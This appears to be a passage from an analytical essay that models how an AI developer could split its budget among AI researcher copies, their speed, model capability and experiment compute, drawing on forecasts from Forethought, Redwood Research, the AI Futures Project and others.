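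A ceiling also favors mixing tiers. Suppose Trammell's ceiling is 100 copies, with no losses below it. Running 100 standard copies costs $720 an hour. Upgrading all of them to Fast mode costs $3,600, and the rest of the budget is enough to move about 20 of them to Ultrafast. The team then does as much work as 360 standard copies would without a ceiling. Spending the whole budget on Ultrafast gives 29 copies, which do as much work as 232 standard ones.

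A minimum level of ability matters because, as in Tadepalli's model, extra copies don't let an AI take on new tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the gain from AI in any field as a product of how many research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A more capable model is most valuable when the tasks left to people delay all the other work.

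### When should money move to experiments?

If the number of copies, their speed and their size all contribute to a single quantity of research labor, the amount of experiment compute affects how large the inference budget should be, but not the best way to divide it.

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with the formula

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labor and Y is the pace of progress. If ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling that extra labor can't raise, no matter how capable or fast it is. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula with α = 0.5 to calculate how fast AI software could improve with unlimited labor and fixed compute. The table adds values from the same formula for ten and a thousand times as much labor.

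| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Forethought expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because a ceiling below 10 or even 30 times the current pace seems implausible. Its other reasons include:

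- Most economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones.
- Those estimates come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could change it a thousandfold or more.
- More efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips.
- Over several years, industries reorganize to make use of whichever input has become abundant, and fast AI researchers might do this within weeks.

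These are good reasons to distrust the lower values of ρ, but they don't show that ρ is close to zero. Forethought also thinks the exact value between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown more than a thousandfold, but the table shows a threefold difference in pace by then.

The direct evidence on AI companies is inconclusive. An analysis of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If the input is raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58 (above 1 means that they are good substitutes). If the input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically compatible with zero, which would mean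 that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The analysts preferred the second version, but its data are weak. They had the ratio of research compute to training compute for only one company in one year, and applied it to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The analysis also doesn't capture the effect of smarter or faster researchers, which companies couldn't easily buy at the time.

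Whatever the value of ρ, the developer should compare what the last dollar buys in each use. Let e be the percentage increase in progress from 1 percent more labor, and x the increase from 1 percent more experiment compute. At the best split,

inference spending / experiment spending = λe / x

The factor λ appears because 1 percent more inference spending buys only λ percent more effective labor. With ρ = −0.4 and ten times as much labor as at the starting point, e is 0.28 and x is 0.72. If λ = 0.5, the developer should spend about five times as much on experiments as on inference. In the example, a developer spending $10,000 an hour on inference would spend about $50,000 an hour on experiments, which covers 25,000 H100s at $2 an hour each.

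Dean forecasts a similar ratio for late 2027, with 35 percent of the company's compute going to experiments and 6 percent to running AI researchers. If that split is the best one, 1 percent more inference should add only about a sixth as much progress as 1 percent more experiment compute. Dean expects the experiments' share to rise from 14 percent at the start of the year, while the researchers' share stays at 6 percent. That shift makes sense if ρ is negative, because experiments then become more valuable as research labor grows.

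Companies may not have followed this rule with human staff. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. A reader of the spending analysis guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its progress 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. If those guesses are right, a company should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on compute. Either the guesses are wrong or something other than salaries limits hiring, such as the time needed to train and manage new staff. A developer can start AI copies much faster than it can hire people, so it could reach the best split sooner.

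More labor of any kind stops helping when the experiment chips are always busy and extra thinking no longer improves the experiments. Suppose each experiment needs 100,000 tokens of thought, which cost $4 at standard prices. The $10,000 hourly budget is then enough to prepare 2,500 experiments. If the chips can run only 1,000 an hour, the last $6,000 doesn't increase the number of experiments run. The developer should spend that money on more chips, unless a stronger model or more thought per experiment would improve the results more.

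Suppose the model's judgment in choosing experiments multiplies the value of every experiment, in addition to its effect on labor. Better judgment then remains valuable even as experiment compute becomes the main constraint and extra copies and speed lose nearly all their value. A larger model could therefore be worth buying even if κ, which measures only labor productivity, is below the break-even value. This is probably the best argument for spending on capability when experiments are scarce.

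Automating more of the research process can also weaken a bottleneck. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth can accelerate despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Its model covers the whole economy, including the extra research that higher output pays for, so it doesn't show how a developer should spend a fixed budget.

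### How do forecasters divide the budget?

Forecasters have had to choose among copies, speed and capability without good estimates of λ or κ. For 2027, Dean assumes a roughly even preference for copies and speed, and describes this choice as naive speculation. In this forecast, the number of copies grows from 300,000 to 600,000 over the year, while their speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens per second. Dean expects a slight shift towards speed in 2028 because extra copies will add less and less as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, and because hardware invented in 2027 will have come into wide use.

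The first reason amounts to a fall in λ, and the second probably to a fall in ε. Either would justify buying more speed, but speed on current hardware costs much more than Dean assumed, which weakens the case for it.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* divides the gains from better algorithms after AI has fully automated AI research. Each tenfold increase in effective compute gives three times as many copies, makes them 1.25 times as fast and raises their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured among human professionals. The author calls this split a guess about one possible tradeoff, which may not be the best.

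A company has several reasons not to put its whole budget into ability. Some tasks benefit more from additional instances than from smarter ones, and the company will probably keep using cheaper, weaker models alongside its best. It may also shorten its training runs to produce several generations of models a year, which favors smaller models. Some improvements only make a model faster or cheaper, so giving them up would not raise its ability by much.

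Which of the three gains is largest depends on λ. Tripling the number of copies multiplies effective labor by 1.6 at λ = 0.4 and by 2.2 at λ = 0.7. If a researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median chooses experiments 3.7 times as well, as the AI Futures Model assumes, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations is worth a factor of about 1.7. Ability is then the largest gain at λ = 0.4 and copies are the largest at λ = 0.7, while speed is the smallest at both values.

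Redwood Research's starting point still gives speed a large role. It is equivalent to 20,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. Only a factor of five comes from thinking faster, and the rest comes from longer hours, better coordination and switching between models. These 20,000 would provide about ten times as much effective labor as a million researchers at human speed if λ is 0.4, and about three times as much if λ is 0.7.

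Greenblatt has also argued that speed makes less capable assistants worth managing, since a senior engineer might put up with much more trouble from junior staff who worked ten times as fast and never stopped. A software engineer replied that even with a good team, the work had never been more than about five times as productive as working alone, because somebody had to explain tasks and correct the results. Faster assistants still need this help, and if it has to come from a human, they just start waiting for it sooner.

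Davidson's model instead converts everything into an equivalent number of parallel copies. For example, if a gain of one standard deviation in ability speeds up research as much as tripling the number of researchers, the model counts it as three times as many copies. Davidson admits that no number of average researchers could match a genius, and that adding actual copies would eventually stop helping. But if each further gain in ability keeps speeding up research by the same proportion, the two errors may roughly cancel.

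This conversion is reasonable for forecasting the total pace of research, but it doesn't show whether the next million dollars would be better spent on real copies or on a more capable model. Davidson's preferred assumption is that ten times the effective training compute makes research four times as fast. In that case, doubling that compute speeds up research more than doubling the number of copies if λ is below 0.6. With the alternative estimate of 2.2 times, λ would have to be below about 0.34. Davidson thought this estimate made extra copies look implausibly good.

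AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the number of parallel workers as a much less natural unit than research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the model, automating coding helps less as experiment compute becomes scarce. The fastest growth in capabilities usually requires AI systems whose improving taste helps them develop systems with even better taste. One of the forecasters expects companies with abundant AI labor to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the model leaves out.

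The AI Futures Model raises coding labor to a power of 0.5 by default, similar to assuming λ = 0.5. It gives training, experiments and automated coders fixed shares of compute instead of calculating the best division, because the developers had limited time and expected other factors to matter more. They were also unsure what "optimal" should mean, since a company trying to have the best model at the end of the year might use all its compute for experiments first and then all of it for training. At the best split between inference and experiments, moving a chip from one to the other wouldn't change the rate of progress. One of the developers suggested checking whether the AI Futures Model meets this condition, and bet that it doesn't.
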